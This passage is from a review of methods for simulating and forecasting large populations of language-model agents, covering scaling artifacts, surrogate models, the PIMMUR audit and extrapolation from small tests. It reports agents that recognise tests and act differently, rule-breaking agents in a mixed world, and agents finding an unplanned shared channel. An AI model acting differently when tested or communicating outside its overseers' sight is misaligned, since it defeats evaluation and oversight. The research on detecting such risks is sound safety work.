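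Wu and Xiao attribute one of their results to the experiment itself, probably wrongly. Agents on a ring repeatedly adopted the majority view among themselves and their four nearest neighbors, and rings of about 30 or more agents had not agreed after 200 rounds. Under this rule, three adjacent agents who share a view never change it, because each always counts at least three of five votes for that view. A longer run would not have produced agreement, so the network caused the failure.

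Large runs also tend to give each agent fewer turns, because every turn costs money. In the million-agent run of OASIS, ordinary agents acted 0.6 times on average. A smaller run with more turns per agent would differ from this one in activity as well as size.

In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues compared networks of 1,000 agents and found that opinions converged more on dense networks than on sparse ones. This difference may simply reflect the number of messages agents heard. Ten times a day for 20 days, two agents spoke and all their neighbors heard them. If speakers had typical numbers of links, an agent heard about 2 messages in total on a network with six links per agent and about 22 on one with 54. With the same schedule and the same number of links per agent, agents in a population of 10,000 would each hear a tenth as many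 messages as agents in a population of 1,000.

### Ceilings and changing measures

A measure already at its maximum cannot show an improvement. Wu and Xiao first tested punishment in populations that already cooperated almost all the time, so it seemed useless at every size. After they lowered cooperation to about 80%, they could measure the effect of punishment, which was about the same at every size. This ceiling can also create a false trend. If 98% of agents cooperate in a small population and 70% in a large one, punishment can add at most 2 points in the first and 30 in the second, so it can seem to work better in the large population.

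Some measures change meaning as the number of agents grows. If each agent independently follows a rule in 99% of rounds, all of them follow it in 90% of rounds with 10 agents, 37% with 100 and 0.004% with 1,000. Reporting the share of agents that follow the rule avoids this problem.

Correlations between averages can also strengthen as a population grows, without any change in behavior. In EconAgent, a simulated economy, language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* replaced the households with fitted formulas and found that the correlation between unemployment and inflation went from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500. The households followed the same formulas at both sizes, but their random differences averaged out in the larger population. If the variance of this noise is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number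 of households, then a correlation r strengthens so that r²/(1 − r²) grows in proportion to N. Starting from −0.29 with 20 households, this predicts −0.83 with 500, close to the measured value.

Guan and colleagues report a similar pattern as a scaling law. In their trust games, each agent decided how much of $10 to send to an anonymous partner, and younger agents sent more than older ones. This gap became clearer as the population grew, but each pair played separately, so adding pairs could only make the measurement more precise.

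### Prompts and models that differ between runs

When a prompt lists every other agent's opinion, a larger population means a longer prompt. Long lists seem to be why GPT-4o's majority force fell as groups grew. Adding a sentence with the totals to the prompt stopped the decline, although Itkin did not check whether the extra sentence itself made a difference. The decline is a real limit for deployed agents that read such lists but is weak evidence about agents that read a short feed, so whether it counts as an artifact depends on the system being studied.

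A prompt can also state the population size, as in Wu and Xiao's donation game. The table shows how often models donated at three stated sizes when they knew nothing about their partner, with 24 decisions per cell.

| Model | 40 participants | 200 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, first set | 71% | 50% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, second set | 83% | 71% | 58% |
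| DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning, first set | 67% | 75% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning, second set | 83% | 46% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two DeepSeek sets changed in opposite directions, so much of this variation is probably chance. Even so, comparing informed agents in a study of 1,000 with uninformed agents in a study of 40 could produce a false effect. Wu and Xiao therefore measured the uninformed rate at each stated size.

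The model can change between runs. Wu and Xiao saw the uninformed rate of giving increase from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name stayed the same. A team that ran its small populations on Monday and its large ones on Friday could mistake such a shift for an effect of scale. Alternating small and large runs reduces this risk.

### When a surrogate is faithful

A surrogate is a stand-in for a language-model agent that takes less compute to run. The stored tables of Flint and colleagues are a favorable case because they cover every memory an agent can have. Most simulations have too many possible inputs for a complete table, so researchers fit a formula or train a small model on a sample of the agent's decisions.

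Itkin argues that the accuracy of such a stand-in depends mainly on what the agents see. His stand-in treats the population as copies of an average agent. If all agents see the same number, such as the national inflation rate, only random variation between them causes errors, and these errors shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of agents.

When agents see different signals, using the average signal to predict how many will act can give the wrong answer. Suppose that an agent that sees a signal g acts with probability g², and that half the agents see 0.2 while the other half see 0.8. The average signal is 0.5, which predicts that 25% of agents act. The correct figure is 34%, the average of 4% and 64%, and adding agents does not remove the error. If the probability rose linearly with g, the average signal would give the correct figure.

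When each agent misreads the signal in its own way, the surrogate stops improving at a population size of about

N* = v/m²,

where m is the average error caused by the curved response and v is the variance of the individual errors. For DeepSeek's decisions about how much to spend, N* was about 25,000. For its decisions about whether to work it was only 29, and the error stayed near 1.8 percentage points from 100 to 3,200 agents. Itkin had predicted that this error would shrink, and he worked out the role of curvature afterwards.

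When a recommender shows each community its own feed, errors are harder to remove because all members of a community err together. Ten communities provide only ten independent errors, whether they contain a thousand agents or a million. Modeling each community separately largely solved this problem in 12 of 13 sets of decisions from different models and prompts.

### What the billion-agent simulation ran

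No language model made any decisions in the billion-agent runs of Light Society, a simulator by Guan and colleagues, although they describe it as a mixture of full language models and distilled ones, which are small models trained to imitate a large one.

Before the simulation ran, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged how about 400,000 sample conversations per topic would change a listener's opinion. Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network on these judgments and used it to fill a table of 900 million entries, one for each combination of 10,000 speaker profiles, 10,000 listener profiles and three possible opinions for each of the two. The simulation looked up every interaction in this table. The profiles came from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and about 100,000 agents shared each one.

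The 200 million agents with the most links were influencers, and the other 800 million only listened. In each of 100 rounds, 1% of the influencers spoke to all the listeners linked to them. An influencer therefore spoke once on average, and about 37% of influencers never spoke. Listeners had fewer than four links on average, so the average listener heard fewer than four messages during the whole run.

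Messages went only from influencers to listeners, so listeners could not affect one another and no collective effect could build up. Each listener depends on the same small number of influencers whether the network has 10,000 agents or a billion, so the average outcome should be the same at both sizes, apart from random fluctuations.

The model's leanings limited persuasion in these runs. When half the influencers agreed that AI automation would lead to mass unemployment and the rest were neutral, listeners moved towards agreement, but when half disagreed instead, listeners mostly became neutral. Listeners moved towards disagreement with the claim that the Earth is flat, even though half the influencers agreed with it. More educated agents were also more persuasive and harder to persuade.

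#### How well the surrogate matched the language model

Guan and colleagues compared the surrogate with the language model in a network of 10,000 agents, where the surrogate made 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the decisions. The opinion curves had similar shapes, but individual decisions matched less well, and accuracy on them was a poor guide to the overall result. For a question about a city on Mars, two versions of the surrogate had almost the same accuracy score (0.843 and 0.835), but the first misjudged the share of listeners who changed their minds by 7.1 percentage points and the second by only 2.5. An error of 7.1 points is large because only about 22% of conversations in tests of this topic changed the listener's mind.

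Five runs of a billion agents each, with different random seeds, gave nearly identical results, with relative fluctuations of at most 0.006%. Independent choices would produce fluctuations of about this size. If 800 million agents chose at random among three opinions, the number choosing each would fluctuate by 0.005%. The agreement between runs rules out chance as an explanation for the results, but not a bias in the table, which would affect every run.

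Guan and colleagues found that fluctuations were 38 to 56 times as large in a network of a million agents as in one of a billion. The language model made half the decisions in the smaller network, and they attribute the increase to the randomness of the live model. But the thousandfold drop in population alone makes fluctuations about 32 times as large.

In *APS*, Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a surrogate adapted from Light Society against complete language-model runs. Several of them had also worked on Light Society. Agents reacted to news of a chemical attack on a subway, chose among five options over eight rounds and saw summaries of their neighbors' choices. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the surrogate's final distribution and the language model's (zero if the two are identical) grew from 0.166 with 10,000 agents to 0.264 with ten million.

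Part of this increase may be an artifact, because the team switched to a different language model for populations of a million or more. But the gap also grew from 0.223 at one million agents to 0.264 at ten million, and both populations used the same model. Accuracy measured at 10,000 agents may therefore not hold at much larger sizes.

Zheng and colleagues propose checking the surrogate throughout the simulation. They query the language model for a random sample of the agents whose answers were estimated, then correct the overall result by the average difference between the model's answers and the estimates. Among 10,000 agents, this reduced the gap from 0.075 to 0.019 with the same number of calls (12,300). A complete run with ten million agents took 80 million calls and less than ten days, so direct comparisons are possible even at that size if the model is cheap enough.

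### The PIMMUR audit

Even if a surrogate matches a language model perfectly, its results may provide no reliable evidence about people. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) sets out six conditions that a simulation should meet before researchers draw conclusions about human society from it. The September 2026 revision applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it, where the information was available |
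|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts do not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the study is testing | 37.7% |
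| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six. To test unawareness, the team showed the studies' instructions to six recent models and asked each to infer the purpose, which they did correctly in 65.2% of cases. In an earlier review of 39 papers with older models, the figure was 50.8%. The team concludes that the problem gets worse as models improve, but the two figures come from different sets of papers. A model that can guess the purpose when asked also may not act on it during a simulation.

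The evidence on steering is weaker. The six models classified 50.6% of prompts as steering agents too much, but the rate for individual models ranged from 27% to 72%, and the models agreed only moderately with human reviewers.

The team also reran five published experiments after changing their designs.

| Published effect | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in fake news spreads | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
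| Friendships and rivalries become balanced | Agents inferred relationships from conversation | Balanced groups of three fell from 61% to 34% |
| Messages survive a chain of retellings | Removed an instruction to be accurate | Messages lost their meaning faster |
| Agents follow the herd | A discussion replaced a count of others' answers | Herding weakened, and in some cases vanished |
| A few agents collect most friendships | Agents no longer saw how many friends others had | The pattern remained |

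Most of these results show an effect becoming weaker, although *The PIMMUR Principles* says that reported effects often vanish or reverse. The retelling experiment comes closest to a reversal, because messages decayed about as fast without the instruction as they did with an instruction to be inaccurate. None of the reruns tested whether an effect depends on population size. They do show that an instruction in the prompts can look like a social phenomenon when a large population repeats it.

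### Validation against people and against agents

Researchers who build large simulations mostly don't claim to predict what people will do. Guan and colleagues want Light Society's results to serve as hypotheses for studies of real people, and they say simulated populations should not replace human participants. Such a simulation can still be useful if it helps researchers decide which experiments to run.

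Some validation covers only the agents' demographics. *GenWorld* (2026) describes a city simulation with more than 200,000 agents whose demographics match census data. This match makes the mix of residents realistic but does not show that the agents behave like real residents.

Other validation compares the agents' behavior with people's. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Light Society's agents offered 41% on average, within the 40–50% typical of people. However, the game is so well known that the models may have recalled the human result. In the PIMMUR audit, at least half the models recognized the purpose of each study of this kind whose prompts the team could check. Comparisons with data absent from the models' training are more convincing.

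A simulation can also match the behavior of human groups without matching that of individuals. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that agents running on a Llama 4 model reproduced the overall pattern of human cooperation in networks, but not the variety of people's strategies or how people responded to others. Such a simulation might help predict the average level of cooperation, but would predict poorly how particular people react to a new incentive.

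Studies of AI agents for their own sake need a different standard. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly excludes them, since a group of machines does not have to resemble a human group. A naming game between identical agents is unrealistic as a model of people, but it may accurately represent thousands of copies of one model deployed by a company. Such a study should use the same model, prompts, memory and contacts as the deployed agents. Agents that recognize a test and behave differently in it are still a problem, because the results would misrepresent how they act in deployment.

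## Predicting a large population from small tests

A test can use the same model, prompts and memory as a planned deployment but include only a tiny fraction of its agents, so researchers may have to extrapolate from 50 agents to a million. They can extend a trend measured at several population sizes, or calculate the group's behavior from one agent's decision rule. They can also work out how often the conditions for a social mechanism arise, and set an upper limit on the rate of events that never occurred in the test.

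### A ladder of sizes

The most direct method is to repeat an experiment at several population sizes, N, and see whether the outcome settles, drifts or switches as N grows. Each size needs enough runs, and everything except N must stay the same, including the number of contacts per agent.

In *WolfSociety*, agents exchange messages over a network and trade in a shared market for 30 simulated days. Harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at a higher price. The researchers define a society as collapsed if harmful information reaches at least 55% of it while prices or liquidity (the ease of trading) break down. They tested six population sizes from 100 to 2,000 agents, with twelve runs per setting, and estimated the share of harmful agents at which half the runs collapse.

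The share of harmful agents needed to bring down the society fell from 4.7% among 100 agents to 2.2% among 2,000, while the number needed rose from about 5 to 44. Extrapolating from the 100-agent test alone would therefore have given an estimate for 2,000 agents that was too low if the number was assumed to stay the same (about 5), or too high if the share was (94).

The critical share fell roughly as N^−ν, with ν = 0.222 and a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.28. Extending this trend gives a critical size for any share of harmful agents. For a share of 1%, starting from the last measured point,

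N_c = 2,000 × 2.2^(1/ν),

which is about 70,000 agents. The interval for ν allows anything from 32,000 to 360,000.

Stopping the tests at a smaller population size makes the estimate much worse. In a separate comparison with sizes up to 1,000 and only six runs per setting, the critical share fell from 5% to 3%. The estimate of ν was 0.181, with an interval from −0.063 to 0.289. The same calculation gives a critical size of about 430,000, but the interval allows anything from 45,000 to no critical size. Some of the extra uncertainty comes from the smaller number of runs.

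Most of the traders followed fixed rules, and a few ran on language models. The pattern persisted without the language models, and replacing them with five other models gave critical shares of 2.6–2.8% at 1,000 agents. The trend is therefore robust, but it mostly describes the rule-based traders.

A short ladder can also make a growing effect look flat. When Flint and colleagues had Qwen populations choose between "Black" and "White", the winner became certain only at about 10,000 agents. If the stronger word's chance of winning follows the approximation Φ(c√N), this implies a c of about 0.03 and the following chances:

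| Number of agents | Chance that the stronger word wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 54% |
| 25 | 56% |
| 50 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% |

With 20 runs per size, each measured chance has a standard error of 11 percentage points. To a tester who stopped at 50 agents, the chance would seem to be about 50% at every size. Reliably telling 54% from 59% takes about 1,700 runs at each size, which is feasible with stored tables of choices but expensive with live models.

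### Finite-size scaling and a misleading match

Finite-size scaling locates a transition and identifies its type from how results change with system size. Researchers vary a control setting and measure how strongly the group average fluctuates. Near a genuine transition, the peak in these fluctuations grows as a power of the system's size, and the exponent depends on the type of transition. If the curves for all sizes coincide after rescaling, researchers can estimate where the transition would occur in an infinite system. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin tested this on the Minority Game, in which players win by choosing the less popular option, and his estimate was within 13% of the known critical point.

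*Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (De Nobili, 2026) applied the method to language models. Copies of a small model occupied a square lattice, and each saw the yes-or-no states of its four neighbors before choosing its own. The control setting was the temperature, which sets how random a model's answers are. In the standard two-dimensional model of a magnet, the peak grows as the lattice's side length to the power of 1.75. The measured exponent was 1.02 for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.01 for Mistral 7B and 1.75 for Phi-4 mini.

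Phi-4 mini's agents hardly responded to their neighbors, although the match strongly suggested that they were aligning with one another. They preferred one answer, and this preference weakened abruptly as the temperature rose. De Nobili considers the match a coincidence. The lattices used for this model had sides of only 10 to 24 agents, and over such a narrow range of sizes, different processes can produce similar exponents.

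The evidence against a true transition came from individual decisions. De Nobili fitted them with the formula

ln[P(yes)/P(no)] = 2(h + Jk),

where h is the agent's own leaning, J is the influence of its neighbors, and k adds +1 for each neighbor in the "yes" state and −1 for each in the "no" state. For Llama at the lowest temperature, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. With all four neighbors on "no", such an agent would still answer "yes" 94% of the time. A scaling exponent is hard to interpret without this kind of check.

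### Calculating the group from one agent

If an agent's decision depends on only a few inputs, researchers can measure that decision across all those inputs and compute what a population of any size would do, including in the limit of an infinite population. They need the exact prompts, a list of what agents can see and a description of who meets whom. They can then check the forecast against a few direct runs.

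This method has the best record so far with language models. Flint and colleagues' stored tables closely reproduced direct runs, and the curves in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* mostly predicted which groups would keep a disfavored opinion. However, those direct runs had far fewer agents than a mass deployment would.

Predicting a large population can also be very cheap. Itkin paid $0.44 for 3,000 DeepSeek decisions in a simulated economy, fitted a formula to them and used it to run the economy on a laptop. Before fitting the formula, he checked whether the outcome depended on the agents' behavior. In the original simulation, EconAgent, unemployment and economic growth had a correlation of −0.918, which resembles a known relationship in real economies. When households decided whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation was −0.998. Output in the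 simulation follows almost directly from the number of people working, so reproducing the correlation is not evidence of how the agents behave.

The correlation between unemployment and inflation depends on behavior. Itkin found a correlation of −0.43 when DeepSeek answered immediately and −0.73 when the model reasoned first, so a decision rule measured without reasoning may be wrong for deployed agents that reason.

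Even with the correct rule, testers need to measure precisely near a tipping point. With a majority force β of 2, a group can get stuck on the disfavored opinion if its bias h is below 0.27. At that boundary, an agent picks the favored opinion 74% of the time when the group is evenly split. A hundred queries measure this percentage to within about 9 points, so h could be anywhere between 0.16 and 0.39, and the tester could not tell whether the group can get stuck. Ten thousand queries reduce the margin to about 1 point.

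Small errors can also accumulate over many rounds. If a calculation adds an error of up to ε in each round, and existing errors grow by a factor of g per round, the total after T rounds is at most

ε(g^T − 1)/(g − 1).

With ε = 1 percentage point and g = 0.5, the total error never exceeds 2 points. If g is 1.2 instead, the upper bound on the error reaches 187 points after 20 rounds, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. Errors grow like this near tipping points, where operators most need a reliable forecast.

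### Exposure times response

Wu and Xiao propose an audit that forecasts one social mechanism at a time. They write its total effect as

E(N) = Σ_j q_j(N)Δ_j(N) + interactions,

where j stands for a pathway by which the mechanism can affect a decision. The exposure q_j is the share of decisions that the pathway reaches, and the response Δ_j is how much it changes a decision when it does. Gossip, for example, can only affect decisions in which the agent has heard something about its partner.

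Researchers can usually calculate exposure from the simulation's code. They measure a language-model agent's response by asking it for one decision at a time. Before the large run, they record the expected shape of the curve, the range of population sizes it covers and the assumption most likely to fail. A fixed checklist limits the explanations they may use afterwards.

#### A worked pathway

Wu and Xiao tested their audit on Axelrod-Python, a program library that other researchers had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each turn, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. One strategy in the test, Grudger, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects for the rest of the match.

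The results fit a simple setup in which half the players are Grudgers and half always defect. Each player has about 60 turns to divide among its N − 1 opponents, so matches get shorter as the population grows. A Grudger can retaliate in every turn except the first. In a match of t turns, the exposure is therefore

q = 1 − 1/t.

Without retaliation, a defector earns 5 points more per turn than the Grudger it plays against. With retaliation, both earn 1. The response is thus 5 points in matches between the two types, which make up about half of all matches. Averaged over all opponents, it is

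Δ = 2.5N/(N − 1).

If Grudgers never retaliated, they would earn (1.5N + 2)/(N − 1) points less per turn than defectors. Subtracting this from qΔ gives the Grudgers' advantage.

| Players | Turns per match | Exposure q | Grudgers' advantage per turn | Advantage if every match has six turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 92% | +0.55 | +0.30 |
| 12 | 5 | 80% | +0.36 | +0.45 |
| 24 | 3 | 67% | +0.09 | +0.52 |
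| 48 | 1 | 0% | −1.57 | +0.55 |
| 96 | 1 | 0% | −1.54 | +0.57 |

Retaliation is beneficial only if it reaches slightly more than 60% of turns. With a fixed budget of turns, it stops being beneficial between 24 and 48 players. If the players follow the same rules but match length stays constant, it is beneficial at every population size.

#### The forecasting record

Wu and Xiao recorded these ten values and ten more for another strategy before running the library. All twenty matched, but their other forecasts were harder. Because the program has no random element, they treat the matches as a check on their derivation rather than a statistical test.

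| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Published model of agents with limited memory | Correct shape, but the predicted crossover was too early by a factor of 2 to 2.5 |
| De Nobili's lattices of language models | No forecast, because the agents' bias and influence on each other were unknown |
| A third case with hidden results | Voided, because the auditor recognized the research |
| DeepSeek's response to a stated percentage of complaints | Met all six criteria |
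| Claude Sonnet 5's response to the same information | Failed all four criteria |

Language-model agents carried out the audits with hidden results. The agents saw descriptions of the methods and may have known the published findings from training. Wu and Xiao judged the outcomes themselves and logged their predictions internally rather than in a public registry.

The forecast for DeepSeek was less demanding than six successes suggest, because it was an interpolation between two known rates. Each prompt mentioned three complaints about a partner, in a population of 8, 40, 200 or 1,000. Earlier tests had already measured the rate of giving as 17% at a population of 8 and 88% at 1,000. A curve drawn between those rates predicted 40% for a population of 40 and 68% for one of 200, each with a margin of 20 points. The observed rates were 50% and 71%.

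Claude Sonnet 5 had ignored population size when it saw only the number of complaints, so it was expected to give at the same rate whatever the stated population. Instead, it responded sharply once the percentage crossed a threshold, and the response measured with one wording did not carry over to another.

Wu and Xiao decline to forecast a total effect if they don't know how every active pathway responds, if a response might change with population size, or if pathways interact in unknown ways. They can still forecast exposure then. For De Nobili's lattices, the missing quantities were h and J, and a forecast that assumed agents mainly followed their neighbors would have been wrong.

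The audit has not yet had a demanding test in a large population of language models. In complete games with 8 and 64 agents, the sum of the pathways matched the total effect exactly, except in the final round, where the forecasts failed. But with 64 agents the mechanism never reached a decision, so the two matched only because both were zero.

### Events that never occurred in the test

A test without a single harmful event still leaves room for many in a large deployment. If an event has probability p per agent per day, the chance of seeing none in n independent agent-days is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of about

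p = 3/n

with 95% confidence. The last column below multiplies this limit by a million agents.

| Agent-days without an event | Upper limit per agent-day | Events per day still possible among a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3 |

The true number of events may be zero. But to show that a million agents would have at most one event per day, a tester would need three million agent-days without an event, which would take a hundred agents 82 years.

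If a behavior spreads between agents, one event can be enough to start a lasting outbreak. When each affected agent passes the behavior on to R others on average, and R is above 1, a single case has a chance of roughly 1 − 1/R of doing so. At R = 2, that is 50%. An event with a probability of one in 100 million per agent-day would occur about 3.7 times a year among a million agents, and with R = 2 the chance of at least one lasting outbreak that year would be about 84%. Ruling out such a rare event through observation would take hundreds of millions of agent-days. It is much faster to introduce the behavior deliberately and check whether R is below 1.

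Testers can also estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, even when it does not misbehave in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a harmful response to each query in a small evaluation, then uses the riskiest queries to predict how high that probability would get among a larger number of queries. For example, the riskiest of 100 queries might have a probability of one in 10 million, the riskiest of 1,000 one in a million, and the riskiest of 10,000 one in 100,000. Extending that trend would give one in 1,000 for the riskiest of a million queries.

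*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory. If F is the share of queries whose risk stays below some threshold, and queries are independent, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is

1 − F^n.

If one query in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, this chance is about 10% for 10,000 queries and practically 100% for a million.

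The test of this approach used only 7,725 queries, made up of 309 requests in 25 wordings each. A random 30% served as the evaluation and the remaining 70% stood in for deployment, so the test extrapolated by a factor of only 2.3. If the split was made between individual wordings rather than whole requests, nearly every request appeared in both sets.

Both papers concern queries to a model, not agents that influence one another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that future queries resemble those in the evaluation. Much of what an agent in a population reads comes from other agents, so its inputs can change as the population grows. Testers can search for the worst inputs instead of waiting for them to appear, but they can find some that would never occur in practice and miss others that would.

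### What makes the forecasts fail

Mixed populations quickly become too varied to test exhaustively. Willis and colleagues' population experiments combined three models with two attitudes, which made six types of user. A group of four can combine six types in 126 ways, and a group of 64 in more than 11 million. Measuring each type's decision rule separately keeps the work manageable, as long as the rule covers how that type responds to the others. The Grok agents in Emergence World broke far fewer rules when they shared a world with other models, so a test of Grok agents alone would have overestimated their misconduct in the mixed world.

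Adversaries may take a route that the tester did not try. *Indirect tipping* measured how many committed agents it takes to replace one convention with another. With eight possible words and a distilled DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the population could cause one change, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Committed agents can also move the population to a third convention first, and from there to their target. This sometimes requires fewer agents, and it can make a change possible that no number of committed agents could achieve directly. A tester who measures only the direct change could therefore overestimate how safe a convention is.

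Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention required less total commitment than the direct change. Once testers have measured the threshold for every pair of conventions, they can search all routes by computer. They should do this at several population sizes, because thresholds can rise or fall as the population grows before they settle, which opens some routes and closes others.

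The environment can change along with the number of agents. Willis and colleagues give the example of many AI assistants using the same online service, which slows down for everyone when demand exceeds its capacity. If the service handles 10,000 requests a minute and each assistant sends five, 100 assistants use 5% of the capacity and 2,000 use all of it. A test with 100 assistants would not reproduce the competition for capacity that matters at 2,000 unless the tester also reduced the capacity.

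*WolfSociety* reran part of the experiment with three assumptions about how liquidity grows with the number of traders. Under all three, the same number of harmful agents did about a sixth as much damage in a society ten times as large. The assumed number of links per agent mattered more. Doubling the average lowered the critical share of harmful agents by 1.7 percentage points, averaged over societies of 300 and 1,000 agents. If agents in a large deployment also have more contacts, a ladder of tests that keeps links per agent constant will underestimate the danger.

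Tests without failures provide weaker evidence when failures are correlated. Suppose 100 copies of a model run for 100 days without a failure, and failures depend on a shared cause, such as a faulty tool update. The 10,000 agent-days then provide closer to 100 independent observations. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 agent-days to about 3% of days, and on one of those days most of a million agents could fail together.

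Forecasts can also go out of date when providers change their models. In Wu and Xiao's tests, the rate of giving jumped from about 60% to 93% within days. The direction of most effects was more stable. For example, agents still gave less after a complaint about their current partner. However, a strong response to percentages in one version was absent in another.

A change in level can matter as much as a change in direction if the system is near a threshold. If each carrier of a harmful idea meets two agents, raising the chance of passing it on from 40% to 60% raises R from 0.8 to 1.2, past the threshold of 1. Operators can detect large shifts with small, regular checks. With 24 decisions per day, a change from 60% to 93% would be about three standard errors. They would have to repeat the forecast after each such shift and whenever they changed the prompts.

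### How researchers and developers test many agents

Flint and colleagues cite two 2025 reports on the risk, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* and the International AI Safety Report, which warned of system-wide failures among interacting agents. Researchers test for such risks by varying the population size, and most of their studies reach large sizes by replacing the language models with substitutes that take less compute to run.

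| Study | Number of agents | What makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| De Nobili | 100 to 1,225 | Small language models |
| *WolfSociety* | 100 to 2,000 | Mostly fixed rules, with a few language models |
| Willis and colleagues | Groups of 4 to 256, population of 512 | Programs written by language models |
| Flint and colleagues | 2 to about 10,000 | Stored choices of language models |
| Wu and Xiao | 6 to 100,000 | Fixed rules, with language models only in games of 8 and 64 agents |

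Willis and colleagues have models write their strategies as programs, a method they designed for developers to use before releasing a model. A model's cooperative strategies should at least produce good results when they are in the majority. Developers can also read the programs and reject dangerous ones. The method assumes that deployed agents would follow fixed strategies, which is less realistic for agents that reconsider their plans at every step.

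Even programs can be fully tested only in small groups. Willis and colleagues recorded each program's response to all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round, four-player game. With 64 players, there would be about 70 billion histories.

OpenAI's July 2026 cybersecurity test shows that developers run very large numbers of agents at once. But it was meant to measure what individual agents could do, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Running many agents at once is a test of a population only if the developer also examines how the agents affect one another.

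### Can small tests support mass deployment?

Wu and Xiao are fairly optimistic. They argue that, before the full run, developers can measure what determines a mechanism's behavior at scale. They also argue that developers can design the system so that a useful mechanism survives, for example by keeping a public record to preserve gossip.

The case for small tests is strongest when agents interact only locally. If influence travels at most r places along a ring in each round, then after T rounds an agent can depend only on others within a distance of rT. A ring with more than about 2rT agents should therefore produce the same average behavior as a much larger one. With r = 1, about 200 agents are enough to predict the first 100 rounds, but predicting 10,000 rounds would take about 20,000. The argument does not hold if agents also read a shared feed. It also applies only to averages and not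 to rare events, which become more frequent as agents are added even if nothing else changes.

Flint and colleagues are more cautious, warning that current tests may miss risks that appear only at particular population sizes. *WolfSociety* likewise recommends varying both the number of agents and the share of harmful ones instead of extrapolating from isolated agents. Neither team rejects small measurements, and Flint and colleagues calculated the behavior of their large populations from single decisions. The disagreement is mainly about how often a forecast will leave out something important.

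The Hugging Face incident supports the cautious view. A forecast based on the intended design would have set agents' exposure to each other's messages at zero, because they were not supposed to share a channel. Measuring how agents respond to messages more precisely would not have corrected that error. A small test could have revealed the channel, but only if agents had been able to explore the same service for long enough and someone had looked for it.

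Developers can extrapolate less by expanding in stages. Going from 100,000 agents to 200,000 means extrapolating by a factor of two, compared with 20,000 for going from 50 to a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests updating forecasts during deployment, which lets operators check whether their assumptions still hold. Staged expansion protects against harm only if operators can detect a problem and reverse it. Removing the newest agents may not be enough, because a harmful convention or infection can persist among those that remain.
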